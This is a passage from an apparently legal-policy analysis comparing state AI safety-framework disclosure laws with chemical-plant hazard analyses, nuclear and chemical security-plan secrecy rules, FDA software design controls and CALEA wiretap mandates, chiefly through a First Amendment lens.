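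The plant must tell the affected workers what it will do, and keep the analysis and the managers' response for as long as the process exists. A team must update the analysis at least every five years. If the plant switches to larger containers in the second year, it must consider the effect on safety before making the change.

Letting managers reject the team's advice should make the team more candid, but the written refusal could cause trouble later. If the valve sticks between tests and someone dies, investigators will ask to see it.

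### A required forecast

Some of the worksheet is fact, such as the location of the hand valve. The rest is prediction, such as how likely the valve is to stick and how much gas would escape. Two good engineers could disagree about those predictions.

Mobil made this point to OSHA in the rulemaking, objecting to mathematical risk estimates because the analysts' "judgements and assumptions" are subjective and their findings are hard to validate. OSHA responded by asking only for a qualitative evaluation of the possible effects on workers. It tells employers in its guidance that a hazard analysis depends on "good judgement".

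A state can cite these hazard analyses to show that, for more than 30 years, federal law has required businesses to write safety forecasts. It can't cite them to show that such forecasts are "purely factual", the phrase in *Zauderer*, because OSHA itself has acknowledged that they involve judgment. A team studying chlorine hazards at a plant also has better evidence than an AI developer. Chemists know how much chlorine kills a person, and the plant can look up how often similar valves have failed, but nobody has comparable records of AI models helping to make weapons.

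### Who may read the analysis inside the plant

OSHA doesn't routinely collect hazard analyses, but a plant must show them to the agency on request, according to OSHA's *Process Safety Management* (2000). The plant must also give employees and their representatives, including unions, access to the analysis and to everything else the standard requires it to write. The analysis is therefore available to regulators and to the workers an accident could harm, but not to the public.

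Companies worried that this access would expose trade secrets. OSHA's answer depends on the reader:

- People who carry out the analysis, write the procedures, investigate accidents or audit compliance get all the information they need, whether or not it is a trade secret. The employer may make them sign confidentiality agreements.
- Other employees and their representatives can also see trade secrets in the documents, but under a more formal procedure borrowed from OSHA's rules on chemical labels and safety data.
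- OSHA's inspectors can see trade secrets but must keep them confidential. Federal law makes unauthorized disclosure a crime.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected an earlier version of the borrowed procedure that let only health professionals see trade secrets, and said that workers and their unions must have access too. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United Steelworkers of Am., AFL-CIO-CLC v. Auchter*, the court also held that the Constitution does not shield trade secrets from the regulatory process. That ruling is of some use against an AI developer that calls its whole framework a trade secret, but it doesn't resolve a claim of compelled speech.

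### What EPA asks about the neighbors

Congress gave EPA a parallel task in the same 1990 law. Roughly 12,000 facilities must now run a risk management program, according to a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which wants stricter rules (Minovi 2026, *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*). Each facility also files a summary, called a risk management plan, with EPA.

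Most of EPA's prevention requirements overlap with OSHA's. But *Prevention Program (Program 3)*, a chapter of EPA's guidance, warns that measures to protect workers can endanger the public. In the chlorine example, the team might recommend a powerful fan, which would protect the worker by clearing gas from the room but would also blow it toward the houses next door.

The plan must also include an *off-site consequence analysis*, which estimates how far a release could spread and how many people live within that distance. EPA sets most of the assumptions for the worst case. The water plant must assume that its largest container empties in ten minutes in a light wind and that the automatic valve does nothing to limit the release. It then draws a circle around the plant at the estimated distance and counts the residents inside. It must also describe a more likely release, and there it can take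 the valve into account.

The arithmetic behind the worst-case figure is objective, but the plant's engineers may think the event it describes is almost impossible. EPA and the Justice Department themselves called worst-case releases ["hypothetical"](#) in 2000.

A company required to publish such a number could complain that the number misleads the neighbors. The AI laws avoid that problem because they let developers choose their own assumptions.

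### From the internet to the reading room

The first plans were due on June 21, 1999. EPA had intended to put them all on the internet, including the worst-case estimates. The FBI and other security agencies objected that a searchable national database would let terrorists rank plants by the number of people an attack could kill. EPA decided not to post the estimates, but anyone could still have requested the files under the Freedom of Information Act and posted them.

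Congress closed that route with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which President Bill Clinton signed on August 5. The law bars government officials from disclosing the consequence sections of the plans to the public, according to a 1999 notice of the same name that EPA issued with the FBI. EPA and the Justice Department wrote permanent rules for access in August 2000.

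Those rules provide access on paper, in 55 reading rooms that the government set up in federal buildings, according to EPA. Visitors who show identification can read the consequence sections for up to ten facilities a month anywhere in the country, plus those for facilities near their home or workplace. They can take notes but can't make photocopies. People can thus learn about a plant near them, while someone compiling a national list of targets would need a lot of time and would leave a record of signatures.

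The restriction binds federal, state and local officials, along with certain contractors and researchers who receive the data from the government. The plant may still publish its own worst-case estimate at any time, and the restriction doesn't stop the neighbor from repeating what is in the notes.

The same act also required facilities that had filed plans to hold a public meeting by February 5, 2000, to discuss what the plans meant for the community, as FindLaw's *Don’t Forget Public Meeting For Risk Management Plans* reports. Congress evidently thought the danger came from putting the estimates in one searchable place, not from local people hearing about them.

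### How the audience changes the speech question

The prediction about the chlorine valve can end up in several places, and a First Amendment challenge would look different in each.

While a hazard analysis stays in the plant's files, the government can argue that writing it is incidental to storing chlorine, much as writing a fire plan is incidental to storing solvents. The standard also requires the plant to control the hazards it finds, which strengthens that argument.

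Once the plant must send its estimates to EPA, the closest precedents are *Sindel* and *Full Value Advisors*, in which courts allowed the government to demand information for its own use. But neither court ruled on a duty to forecast a disaster, so a challenger could argue that both cases cover only facts the business already has.

Mandatory publication is harder to defend, especially when the company itself must speak to the public. When EPA releases a plan, the company has spoken only to the agency, though it knows others will read the plan. At the public meeting in 2000, the company had to address its neighbors directly, which is closer to the clinic notice in *NIFLA*. The AI laws take the more vulnerable approach by requiring developers to post their frameworks on their own websites.

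Secrecy rules raise the opposite First Amendment question because they restrict speech instead of compelling it. The 1999 act is fairly safe from challenge because it mostly limits what officials do with government files. In December 1999, in *Los Angeles Police Department v. United Reporting Publishing Corporation*, the Supreme Court similarly treated a California law limiting access to arrested people's addresses as a refusal to hand over information, not a ban on speaking. That reasoning would not support a law that forbade a plant to discuss its own risks. Site security plans, which describe defenses against attackers, have stricter secrecy rules.

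### The 2024 amendments and public access today

Over the past decade, EPA has repeatedly changed its rules on how much plants must disclose. Its 2017 rule added duties on prevention and public information, but most of them never took effect, according to EPA's history, and a 2019 rule repealed or weakened many of them. The Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention rule, published in March 2024, restored many.

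The 2024 rule requires plants to give information about their chemicals and accident history to anyone who lives or works within six miles and asks for it. It also requires plants to list in their filed plans some of the safety recommendations they have declined, with reasons. This would move part of the managers' written answer from the plant's files into a government filing. Plants have until May 2027 to start providing the information and until May 2028 to update their plans.

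Several states and industry groups sued over the rule in May 2024, as Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* recounts. That December, EPA refused an industry request to reconsider the rule, but in March 2025, under a new administration, it announced that it would.

On February 24, 2026, EPA proposed to undo much of the rule. The proposal would limit the public information provisions and remove requirements that EPA considers duplicates of OSHA's, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements*. OMB, the White House budget office, lists estimated savings of about $235 million to $242 million a year and says the disclosure changes aim to balance long-term public access against site security. The comment period has closed. In August, Spencer Fane wrote in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026)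 that it expected a final rule before the end of the year, but EPA does not appear to have issued one as of early December.

For now, the public can get most of a plan without visiting a reading room. In April 2026 EPA released a database of the plans, without the consequence sections, through its online library of public records. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, used the database to analyze the facilities. The government still releases the worst-case estimates only under the restrictions that followed the 1999 act.

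## Confidential security plans at nuclear plants and chemical facilities

Some plants must also write plans for stopping an attacker. These plans would help an attacker, so federal law requires nuclear plants to keep theirs secret. Until 2023, it required the same of chemical facilities that terrorists might target.

### The plans behind a reactor license

Running a commercial reactor in the United States requires a license from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Applicants must submit a physical security plan describing their guards, barriers and alarms. Once the NRC approves the plan, the operator must follow it and get the agency's permission for any change that would make it less effective. An AI developer, by contrast, can relax its framework first and has up to 30 days to explain the change.

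The NRC, not the operator, sets the standard that the plan must meet. An NRC guide, *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants Licensed*, summarizes it as "high assurance" that the plant's activities don't pose an unreasonable risk to public health and safety. The NRC judges this against a *design basis threat*, its description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. Every guard must also take part in a yearly exercise against a mock attacking force.

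Since 2009, operators have needed a second plan, for cyberattacks. *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* (10 C.F.R. § 73.54) requires an operator to identify the digital systems that matter for safety, security or emergency response. The plan must explain how the operator would detect an attack, limit the damage, fix the weakness and restore the system. The operator submits the plan to the NRC for approval but keeps the detailed procedures at the plant, where inspectors can read them. It must keep its records until the NRC ends the license.

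A separate rule requires operators to tell the NRC about certain cyberattacks. Operators have never filed a notice under it, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), because they have used the older channels for reporting safety and security events. The agency now proposes to rely on those channels alone.

### Safeguards Information

The NRC calls the details of a plant's defenses *Safeguards Information*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information* lists the protected details, which include the physical security plan, alarm layouts, patrol routes, and the size and arrival times of response forces. None of this is classified, but the NRC's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008) says plants must handle it more like classified material than like ordinary business secrets.

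If a guard reports that no camera covers one side of a pump house, the part of her report that describes the gap is Safeguards Information while the gap remains. Even after the plant installs a camera, the NRC considers whether the report would help someone attack a similar plant.

A colleague who wants to read the report must need it for work and pass both an FBI criminal history check and a background check for trustworthiness. Members of Congress and some other officials are exempt from the checks. The plant must lock up the report when nobody is using it, and anyone who mails it must use two sealed envelopes.

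The guard must still protect the report after she leaves her job. If she gives a copy to a journalist, the journalist may be breaking the law by passing it on, because the rules apply to anyone who "produces, receives, or acquires" the information. According to the NRC's *Summary of Safeguards Information Requirements* (2003), the maximum fine at the time was $120,000 per violation, and a willful violation is a felony.

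Congress limited the NRC's power to keep security details confidential in the Atomic Energy Act. According to the text on FindLaw, the NRC must apply "the minimum restrictions needed" and may protect details only if releasing them would significantly increase the likelihood of theft or sabotage. It can't withhold information from the responsible congressional committees under this power, and courts can review its decisions about what the law covers.

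Critics thought the NRC was going beyond those limits when it proposed broader rules in 2005. The agency received 622 nearly identical letters from the public, along with 25 others (NRC, 2006). Many commenters accused it of trying to silence people who wanted safer plants, and some asked for a way to appeal when it labeled a document Safeguards Information. The NRC denied wanting to silence anyone. It said appeals would be cumbersome and that the public could comment on the general categories instead. Commenting on the categories does little to help someone who accepts them but thinks the agency has put a harmless document in one of them.

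In June 2026 the NRC proposed loosening both its security and secrecy rules. The NRC (2026) called the package one of its most significant modernization efforts in recent years. Each guard would face a mock attack every three years instead of every year. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the plan would let plant owners "dramatically weaken" their defenses to save money.

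The proposal would also let people view Safeguards Information on suitably protected networked computers and discuss it over commercially available encrypted calls. The NRC now calls its existing rules on electronic handling "very restrictive" and out of step with the information's unclassified status. A challenger could quote that admission, although it concerns handling the documents rather than publishing them. The proposal still appears to be pending. On October 28, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same executive order.

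### The chemical facility program and its end

In 2007, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began a similar program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. A fertilizer distributor with a large stock of ammonium nitrate, for example, had to describe its holdings in an online questionnaire. DHS released the facilities it considered low-risk from the program and sorted the rest into four tiers, with Tier 1 the most dangerous.

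The distributor then had to assess its vulnerabilities and write a site security plan. The plan had to meet 18 performance standards, covering subjects such as access control, theft prevention and computer security. DHS expected more of a Tier 1 site than of a Tier 4 site. Congress barred DHS from rejecting a plan for lacking a particular measure, so the distributor could propose cameras and guards instead of a higher fence, as long as the whole plan met the standards. Congress exempted public water systems, so the program did not cover chlorine at a municipal water plant.

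DHS protected these documents as *Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information*. The label covered the vulnerability assessments, the security plans and the department's letters about them. Only people who needed the information for their work and had completed DHS training could read it. Improper disclosure could lead to a civil penalty, which is milder than the felony charge possible for Safeguards Information.

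The program's legal authority lapsed in July 2023. The House had voted overwhelmingly to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul objected to passing the bill quickly in the Senate. *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026 by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that DHS discontinued the program and that facilities now manage their own security risks. They also lost their only way to check employees against the federal terrorist watchlist. The number of staff at DHS's cybersecurity agency working on chemical facilities fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025.

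A facility may still follow its old plan, but DHS can no longer require it to. In January 2024, a hacker broke into the online system that held the department's copies of the plans. DHS told facilities that June that the intruder might have seen security plans, though it had found no evidence that anyone had taken data. It is unclear what DHS has done with the files since. The department probably can no longer penalize someone for sharing an old plan, because its power to protect the information came from the lapsed program.

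### Writing a plan and keeping it secret

A company can object that having to write a security plan is compelled speech, which is a different First Amendment complaint from objecting to a ban on publishing the plan. The compelled-speech objection is weak for a reactor operator because the NRC sets a standard for the plant's actual defenses and the plan goes only to people who need it. *Sindel* and *Full Value Advisors* also support requiring the plan.

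The secrecy rules forbid true speech because of what it reveals, so after *Chiles* a court might well apply strict scrutiny. Unlike the restrictions on worst-case chemical release data, the Safeguards Information rules also bind the company that wrote the plan, so the government can't defend them simply as a refusal to release its own files.

No court appears to have decided a First Amendment challenge to the rules on Safeguards Information or Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information. The lack of rulings is weak evidence that the rules are constitutional, because reactor operators, who depend on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval and have their own reasons to keep their defenses secret, are unlikely to sue. The people most likely to sue are former guards, journalists and local opponents of a plant.

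*San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* came close to testing whether the government can punish someone for repeating sensitive security information. A citizens' group in California wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to share such information in a closed hearing. Judge Sidney Thomas treated the request as a question of environmental and public records law, and the Ninth Circuit ruled for the NRC in 2011. The court did not consider punishment because the group was asking for information it didn't have.

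The other close case is *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. According to MTSU's First Amendment Encyclopedia, Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. The government replied that the article contained Restricted Data, a category of nuclear weapons secrets under the Atomic Energy Act.

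Judge Robert Warren blocked publication with a *prior restraint*, an order that stops speech before it happens. Courts almost never allow such orders, but he relied on an older Supreme Court case that left open the possibility of them in a narrow area of national security. The government dropped the case that September after other publications printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on the order.

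The case helps the NRC a little, because it also involved technical details whose publication could help someone cause mass deaths. But it was one trial judge's decision about bomb design, which is much more dangerous to publish than a gap in a plant's camera coverage.

The journalist would probably have a better chance in court than the guard. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review before publishing it. The government could argue that the guard also accepted a duty of secrecy when she was given access, though unlike Snepp she works for a private company. The journalist could cite *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), in which the Court protected a radio host who broadcast a phone call that someone else had illegally recorded. That call was about a union's pay negotiations, and the Court left open whether a stronger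 government interest could justify a different result. Preventing an attack on a reactor could well be such an interest.

### Secrecy by default and publication by default

The state AI laws start from the opposite assumption about who should read the document.

| | Reactor security plan | Chemical site plan, until 2023 | AI safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| License from the regulator | Required | Not required | Not required |
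| Official approval of the plan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Default | Secret | Secret | Public |
| Who decides what to withhold | The NRC, within limits set by Congress | DHS, within limits set by Congress | The developer, for reasons listed in the law |
| Can the company publish everything anyway? | No | No | Yes, as far as the AI laws are concerned |

The AI laws let a developer publish details it could have redacted, so they avoid the restraint on speech that the nuclear rules impose. But they create a more serious compelled speech problem because they require the developer to address the public.

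A developer could cite the nuclear program to argue that a state should accept frameworks in confidence, since the public has relied for decades on security plans it can't read. Confidential submission would burden speech less than publication does. The state's best reply is that the NRC approves the plans, inspects the plants and can shut them down. No official in California has comparable powers over AI developers, so public scrutiny has to provide some of that oversight. The developer could answer that California is free to create an office with those powers.

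The comparison to security plans also fits only part of a developer's safety framework. A description of how the developer guards model weights is like a security plan, and there is a strong case for keeping it secret. An assessment of how a model could cause mass deaths is more like a reactor operator's analysis of possible accidents, much of which the NRC makes public.

### What a license changes

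A licensing requirement makes it easier for the government to argue that a security plan is incidental to the conduct it regulates. The NRC can refuse to let a company run a reactor, and it uses the plan to decide whether the company can run one safely.

The government might also argue that the operator agreed to write the plan in return for the license. That argument is weaker, because the government generally can't require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit. The counselor who won in *Chiles* held a state license, as did some of the pregnancy clinics that won in *NIFLA*. The license also can't justify applying the secrecy rules to journalists, who don't hold one.

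AI developers don't need a license. The closest requirement is the ownership statement that New York and Illinois require, but no official judges whether a company's models are safe as part of it. The duty to follow the framework is therefore the main way a state can tie its law to conduct.

The lapsed chemical program is a better precedent on this point than the nuclear one. A fertilizer distributor needed no license from DHS but still had to write and follow a security plan, and DHS could order a facility to stop operating if it refused to comply. However, DHS also judged each plan against performance standards, and the AI laws have no such standards.

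Licensing AI developers might strengthen the conduct argument, but it would create another First Amendment problem. If a court treated releasing a model as speech, requiring an official's permission first would look like a prior restraint. A reactor operator can't raise that objection, because running a reactor doesn't express anything. The Senate proposal to let the government block unsafe models would have to overcome the prior restraint objection.

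## Design controls for medical device software

Since 1997, the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required medical device makers to follow *design controls*, which include documenting how they design a product before they sell it. Reactor operators and chemical plants, by contrast, write plans for running equipment that already exists. Many medical devices are software, and no older program comes closer to government control over how companies develop software.

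### The recalls behind the rule

FDA's first manufacturing rule for devices, issued in 1978, covered how companies made and stored devices but not how they designed them. FDA later found that design flaws accounted for about 44 percent of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989, according to its *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996). A later study of software recalls from fiscal years 1983 to 1991 attributed more than 90 percent of software-related failures to design errors, usually because nobody had validated the software before routine production. Congress authorized design controls in 1990, and FDA adopted them in 1996.

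FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) attributes 242 of the 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software failures. Most of these, 192, involved defects that the company introduced while changing software already on the market. Design controls took effect only in June 1997, so these figures explain why FDA wanted them but don't show that they worked.

Such figures would still help FDA in court. The D.C. Circuit rejected the conflict minerals statement partly because Congress had gathered no evidence that it would help. FDA could point to hundreds of recalls, while the states that passed AI laws had no comparable record of catastrophes caused by poor model development.

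### From plan to design file

Design controls apply to medium- and high-risk devices, and to some low-risk ones, including any that run on software. The 1996 rule divided the work into nine parts:

1. Plan the work, assign responsibility for it, and update the plan as the design evolves.
2. Write down the *inputs*, meaning what the device must do, for whom and under what conditions.
3. Produce the *outputs*, such as specifications, code and labels, in a form that someone can check against the inputs.
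4. Review the design formally at set stages.
5. *Verify* it, by testing whether the outputs meet the inputs.
6. *Validate* it, by testing whether the finished product meets users' needs and its intended use.
7. Transfer the design correctly into production.
8. Test, review and approve any change before making it.
9. Keep a *design history file* with the records needed to show that the company followed its plan and the rule.

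Verification and validation catch different mistakes. A program that calculates perfectly with the wrong medical formula could pass verification, but it should fail validation.

Companies told FDA that the rule would stifle creativity and let inspectors second-guess engineers. FDA replied that design controls apply only after a company has decided to develop a design, not to research or feasibility studies. It also said that the statute bars it from using design controls to evaluate whether a device is safe or effective, so its inspectors examine the company's process. But FDA also insisted that the design inputs themselves be appropriate, so a company with complete records still breaks the rule if its written requirements ignore the device's intended use.

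### The 2026 quality regulation

On February 2, 2026, FDA replaced the 1996 text with the Quality Management System Regulation, which makes ISO 13485, a private international standard, binding on device makers. FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) calls the old and new requirements "substantially similar", and the design sequence remains in Clause 7.3 of the standard. A state might one day turn a private AI standard into law in the same way.

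The new text is weaker on independent review. The old rule required each design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. The standard requires representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists, and FDA says companies may choose who attends.

However, FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) confirms that its inspectors may now read reports of internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which its old rule exempted from inspection. Companies wanted to keep that exemption, and some warned that without it the reports would become less complete or less useful. FDA answered that regulators abroad could already see these records.

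It is less clear how often inspectors will read internal audit reports. A day after the change, FDA's website still listed as current an older policy against reviewing them during routine inspections, according to Ropes & Gray's *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026). RAPS's *FDA Official Details Top Observations from QMSR Inspections* reports that an FDA official has since said investigators need a reason to open internal audit files. The new regulation lets inspectors see more records, but it doesn't give the public access to them, because FDA still has to protect the confidentiality of the records it collects.

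### An update to an insulin program

A company sells a phone app that tells people with diabetes how much insulin to inject. One user is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate and needs one unit for every 10 grams, or 6 units. The user's blood sugar is 200 and the target is 100. Each unit lowers blood sugar by about 50, so the app adds 2 units and recommends 8.

This calculation ignores any insulin still working from an earlier injection. The company writes an update that subtracts it, so if 2 units are still active, the program recommends 6.

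But the new code uses the phone's local clock to calculate the time since the last injection. A user flying from New York to London injects insulin shortly before landing, and the phone's clock then jumps ahead five hours. The program treats the earlier dose as used up and recommends 8 units again. The 2 extra units could lower the user's blood sugar by another 100, which could be fatal.

Before releasing the update, the company needs records covering the following points, though it can choose their format.

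| Record | What it would contain for this update |
|---|---|
| Plan for the change | The reason for it, and who will write, test and approve the code |
| Revised inputs | Subtract active insulin, and measure elapsed time correctly when the clock changes |
| Risk analysis | A clock change could cause an overdose, so the code must use a time source that ignores time zones |
| Revised outputs | The new formula, code and user instructions |
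| Design review | The version reviewed, the date, the reviewers and their findings |
| Verification results | Doses checked against hand calculations, including after a five-hour clock change |
| Validation results | Tests of the finished program under realistic conditions, showing that users get and understand the right dose |
| Transfer and approval | A signed approval, and a check that the released version is the one the company tested |

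A company could fill in every row and still miss the clock problem if nobody on the team thought of air travel. The records would help investigators find out whether the team overlooked the hazard or knew about it and shipped the update anyway.

These records stay with the company unless FDA asks for them. But because this update changes the dose, the company would probably also need FDA's permission to sell the new version. Most medium-risk devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. High-risk devices generally need full approval based on evidence of safety and effectiveness.

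### Change control plans for AI-enabled devices

A separate submission for every update would be slow for a company that retrains its software often. In December 2022 Congress authorized *predetermined change control plans*, which let a company get future changes authorized in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts for AI-enabled devices:

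- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, which covers data, retraining, performance and updates;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the company will reduce the risks.

The insulin company might replace its fixed estimate of how long insulin lasts with a machine learning model. Its plan could allow retraining every six months on new patient data, set a maximum error on a fixed set of test cases, and require the company to keep the old version if the new one exceeds that limit. FDA would review the plan along with the device. The company would then not need a new submission to release a retrained version that stayed within the plan. Extending an adult program to children would fall outside the plan and probably require a new submission. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes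 an August 2025 version of the guidance that includes a flowchart for such decisions.

An AI developer's safety framework also contains promises about future models, but no official approves them. FDA, by contrast, decides whether a device maker's limits are acceptable before the company relies on them.

### FDA's losses over product claims

Nobody appears to have brought a prominent First Amendment challenge to design controls. But Wiersum (2018) recounts a series of First Amendment defeats for FDA, beginning in the 1990s, when it tried to control what companies say about their products. In *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on advertising particular compounded drugs, which pharmacists mix for individual patients. The Court said that restricting speech must be a last resort.

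The best-known later defeat is *United States v. Caronia* (2012), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Alfred Caronia sold Xyrem, which FDA had approved for narcolepsy patients. The government recorded him promoting it for other conditions, including insomnia and fibromyalgia. Doctors may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for *off-label* uses like these, but a jury convicted Caronia of conspiring to sell a misbranded drug.

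The Second Circuit threw out the conviction by a 2–1 vote. It held that the government had prosecuted Caronia for his words, and it read the drug statute as not criminalizing truthful promotion of a lawful off-label use, to avoid a First Amendment problem. The court reasoned that the government could not easily justify barring a salesman from discussing uses that doctors were free to prescribe, and suggested alternatives such as warnings or limits on off-label prescribing.

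The government had a serious counterargument. Whether a product needs FDA's permission for a use depends on its *intended use*, and a seller's statements are often the best evidence of what the seller intends. David Vladeck, a Georgetown law professor, argues in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Constitutional Scholar Explains How First Amendment Applies to Drug and Device Promotion* (2017) that the crime is the sale, that the speech is only evidence of it, and that people have misconstrued *Caronia*. The opinion gives him some support, because the court did not rule out using promotion as evidence of intended use. It found that the prosecutors had treated the promotion itself as the crime.

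*Caronia* therefore doesn't undermine FDA's requirement that the insulin company keep a design file. The requirement applies because the company makes a dosing program, regardless of what its salespeople say about it. The decision matters more for rules about a company's public statements, and it binds federal trial judges in New York, who could hear a challenge to the RAISE Act.

### Decision software as device or information

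Software makes FDA's distinction between products and speech harder to maintain. A dosing formula in a medical textbook is plainly speech, but a program that applies the same formula can be a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some *clinical decision software* from device regulation. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records or published studies.
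3. It supports a health professional's decisions.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

The insulin program fails the third condition because patients use it themselves.

In September 2022, FDA issued guidance that read the exemption narrowly, excluding software that gave a single recommendation or supported time-critical decisions. Barbara Evans, a professor of law and engineering at the University of Florida, petitioned FDA to change the guidance. She argued that it kept physicians from fully disclosing critical health information, according to FDAnews' *Petitioner Says FDA's Clinical Decision Software Guidance Violates First Amendment*. In an article summarized on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Evans calls the result content-based regulation of physicians' professional speech. *Regulating Information as Medicine* (2024) also argues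 that FDA can't escape the First Amendment by calling information a product, though it accepts that the agency can oversee medical software within constitutional limits.

Ropes & Gray's *The Biden Administration's Swan Song on Digital Health* (2025) reports that FDA rejected Evans's petition and another one on January 17, 2025. The case for regulation is that a program does more than inform. If a doctor can't see how it reached an answer, or has no time to check, a coding error can hurt a patient much as a faulty pump can. In response, Evans can cite *Sorrell*, in which the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. *Chiles* now also makes it harder to give professionals' speech less protection.

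Congress's fourth condition handles this disagreement sensibly, because a program works much like a textbook when it shows a doctor its sources and reasoning, and more like an instrument when it gives an answer the doctor can't check.

A year later, FDA gave up part of the position it had defended. Its revised guidance of January 6, 2026 no longer treats time-critical use as disqualifying, according to Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* (2026). FDA also said it would not enforce device rules against some software that gives only one "clinically appropriate" recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA hasn't changed its reading of the statute on this point, so the agency could resume enforcement. No court has decided the First Amendment question in this dispute.

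### Testing without an intended use

Design controls give states good support for requiring AI developers to plan their tests, record the results and test again after significant changes. Under both design controls and AI safety protocol laws, the company works out much of the technical detail itself, and someone can later compare its conduct with its documents. FDA's recall figures also make it reasonable to require a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model.

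The comparison fails at validation. The insulin program performs one task, so its maker can define a correct dose and measure how often the program produces one. A general-purpose model may perform many tasks, from writing code to answering chemistry questions. Its developer can list intended uses in a transparency report, but the catastrophic risk assessment mostly concerns uses that the developer forbids. Device makers must consider user error, but they don't ordinarily have to forecast whether a criminal could use their product to build a weapon.

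The other large difference is that FDA evaluates many devices before they go on sale. Its inspectors can leave safety judgments out of their design reviews partly because other FDA staff do this evaluation. The AI laws contain the process rules without it. A state could point out that most low-risk devices need no clearance, yet those that run on software must still follow design controls. That precedent is useful but limited, because FDA can still act against an unsafe device, and it is illegal to sell a device made in violation of the quality regulation.

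A developer could also point to FDA's decision not to apply design controls to research, since the internal-use summaries may cover models that a company hasn't yet designed any product around. The state's best answer is that a model writing code inside a laboratory is already in use, whatever the company calls the project.

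## Mandated capabilities, from wiretap access to AI shutdown

Design controls govern how a company develops a product. Some laws go further and require the product to have a particular capability. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires phone companies to build networks that the police can wiretap. California's legislature passed a similar bill in 2024 that would have required AI developers to be able to shut down their models. A state defending such a law would argue that it regulates what a machine does and barely affects speech. The best counterargument comes from Apple, which told a court in 2016 that an order to write software was compelled speech.

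### What phone companies must build

Tapping a copper phone line was easy. Mobile phones and features like call forwarding made it harder, and the FBI told Congress of 183 instances in which technical obstacles had kept investigators from fully carrying out authorized surveillance. Under U.S. Congress' *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), a phone company's network must be able to do four things:

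1. isolate one customer's communications and let the government intercept them without picking up anyone else's;
2. isolate the signaling information that shows where those communications come from and go;
3. deliver both to a place away from the company's premises;
4. do all this unobtrusively, while protecting other customers' privacy and the secrecy of the investigation.

CALEA doesn't authorize wiretaps. Investigators still need a court order or other lawful authority, and a phone company employee must take part in activating each interception at the company's switches.

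Congress left the engineering to the industry. Law enforcement agencies can't use the act to require a specific design or forbid a new feature. A company that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant, which is called a *safe harbor*. Anyone who thinks the standard is deficient can ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to write a better one. Companies must provide the capabilities even if the industry never writes a standard.

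The act also requires a phone company to decrypt a customer's call only if the company supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. The company therefore doesn't have to decrypt calls that customers encrypt with someone else's app, and it can sell encryption without keeping a key.

The wiretap rules also require a compliance program. A phone company must put a senior officer in charge of interceptions and write procedures for its staff, according to PocketLaw's *Policies and procedures for employee supervision and control*. It must also tell the affected law enforcement agencies if someone compromises a lawful wiretap or carries out an illegal one on its premises, according to FindLaw's copy of the same regulation. The company files its procedures with the FCC before it starts service and again within 90 days of changing them. The FCC can order changes to the procedures,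 which it doesn't make public. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act Electronic Filing System (CEFS)* (2023) estimates that an electronic filing takes about five hours.

These filings fit comfortably within *Sindel* and *Full Value Advisors* because the government is their only audience. They also describe equipment and procedures that the law requires anyway, so it is easy to call the writing incidental.

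### Two lawsuits about statutory reach

After two years of proceedings and negotiations with the FBI, a telecommunications industry group published a standard. The Justice Department and the FBI wanted nine more capabilities, known as the punch list. The FCC added four of them in full and two in part. Phone industry associations sued over the four added in full, as did privacy and civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the ACLU.

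One of the four would have required phone companies to hand over every digit a customer pressed after a call connected, such as an account number entered during a call to a bank. The government argued that investigators could get these digits with a *pen register* order, which was meant for collecting dialed phone numbers and doesn't require probable cause.

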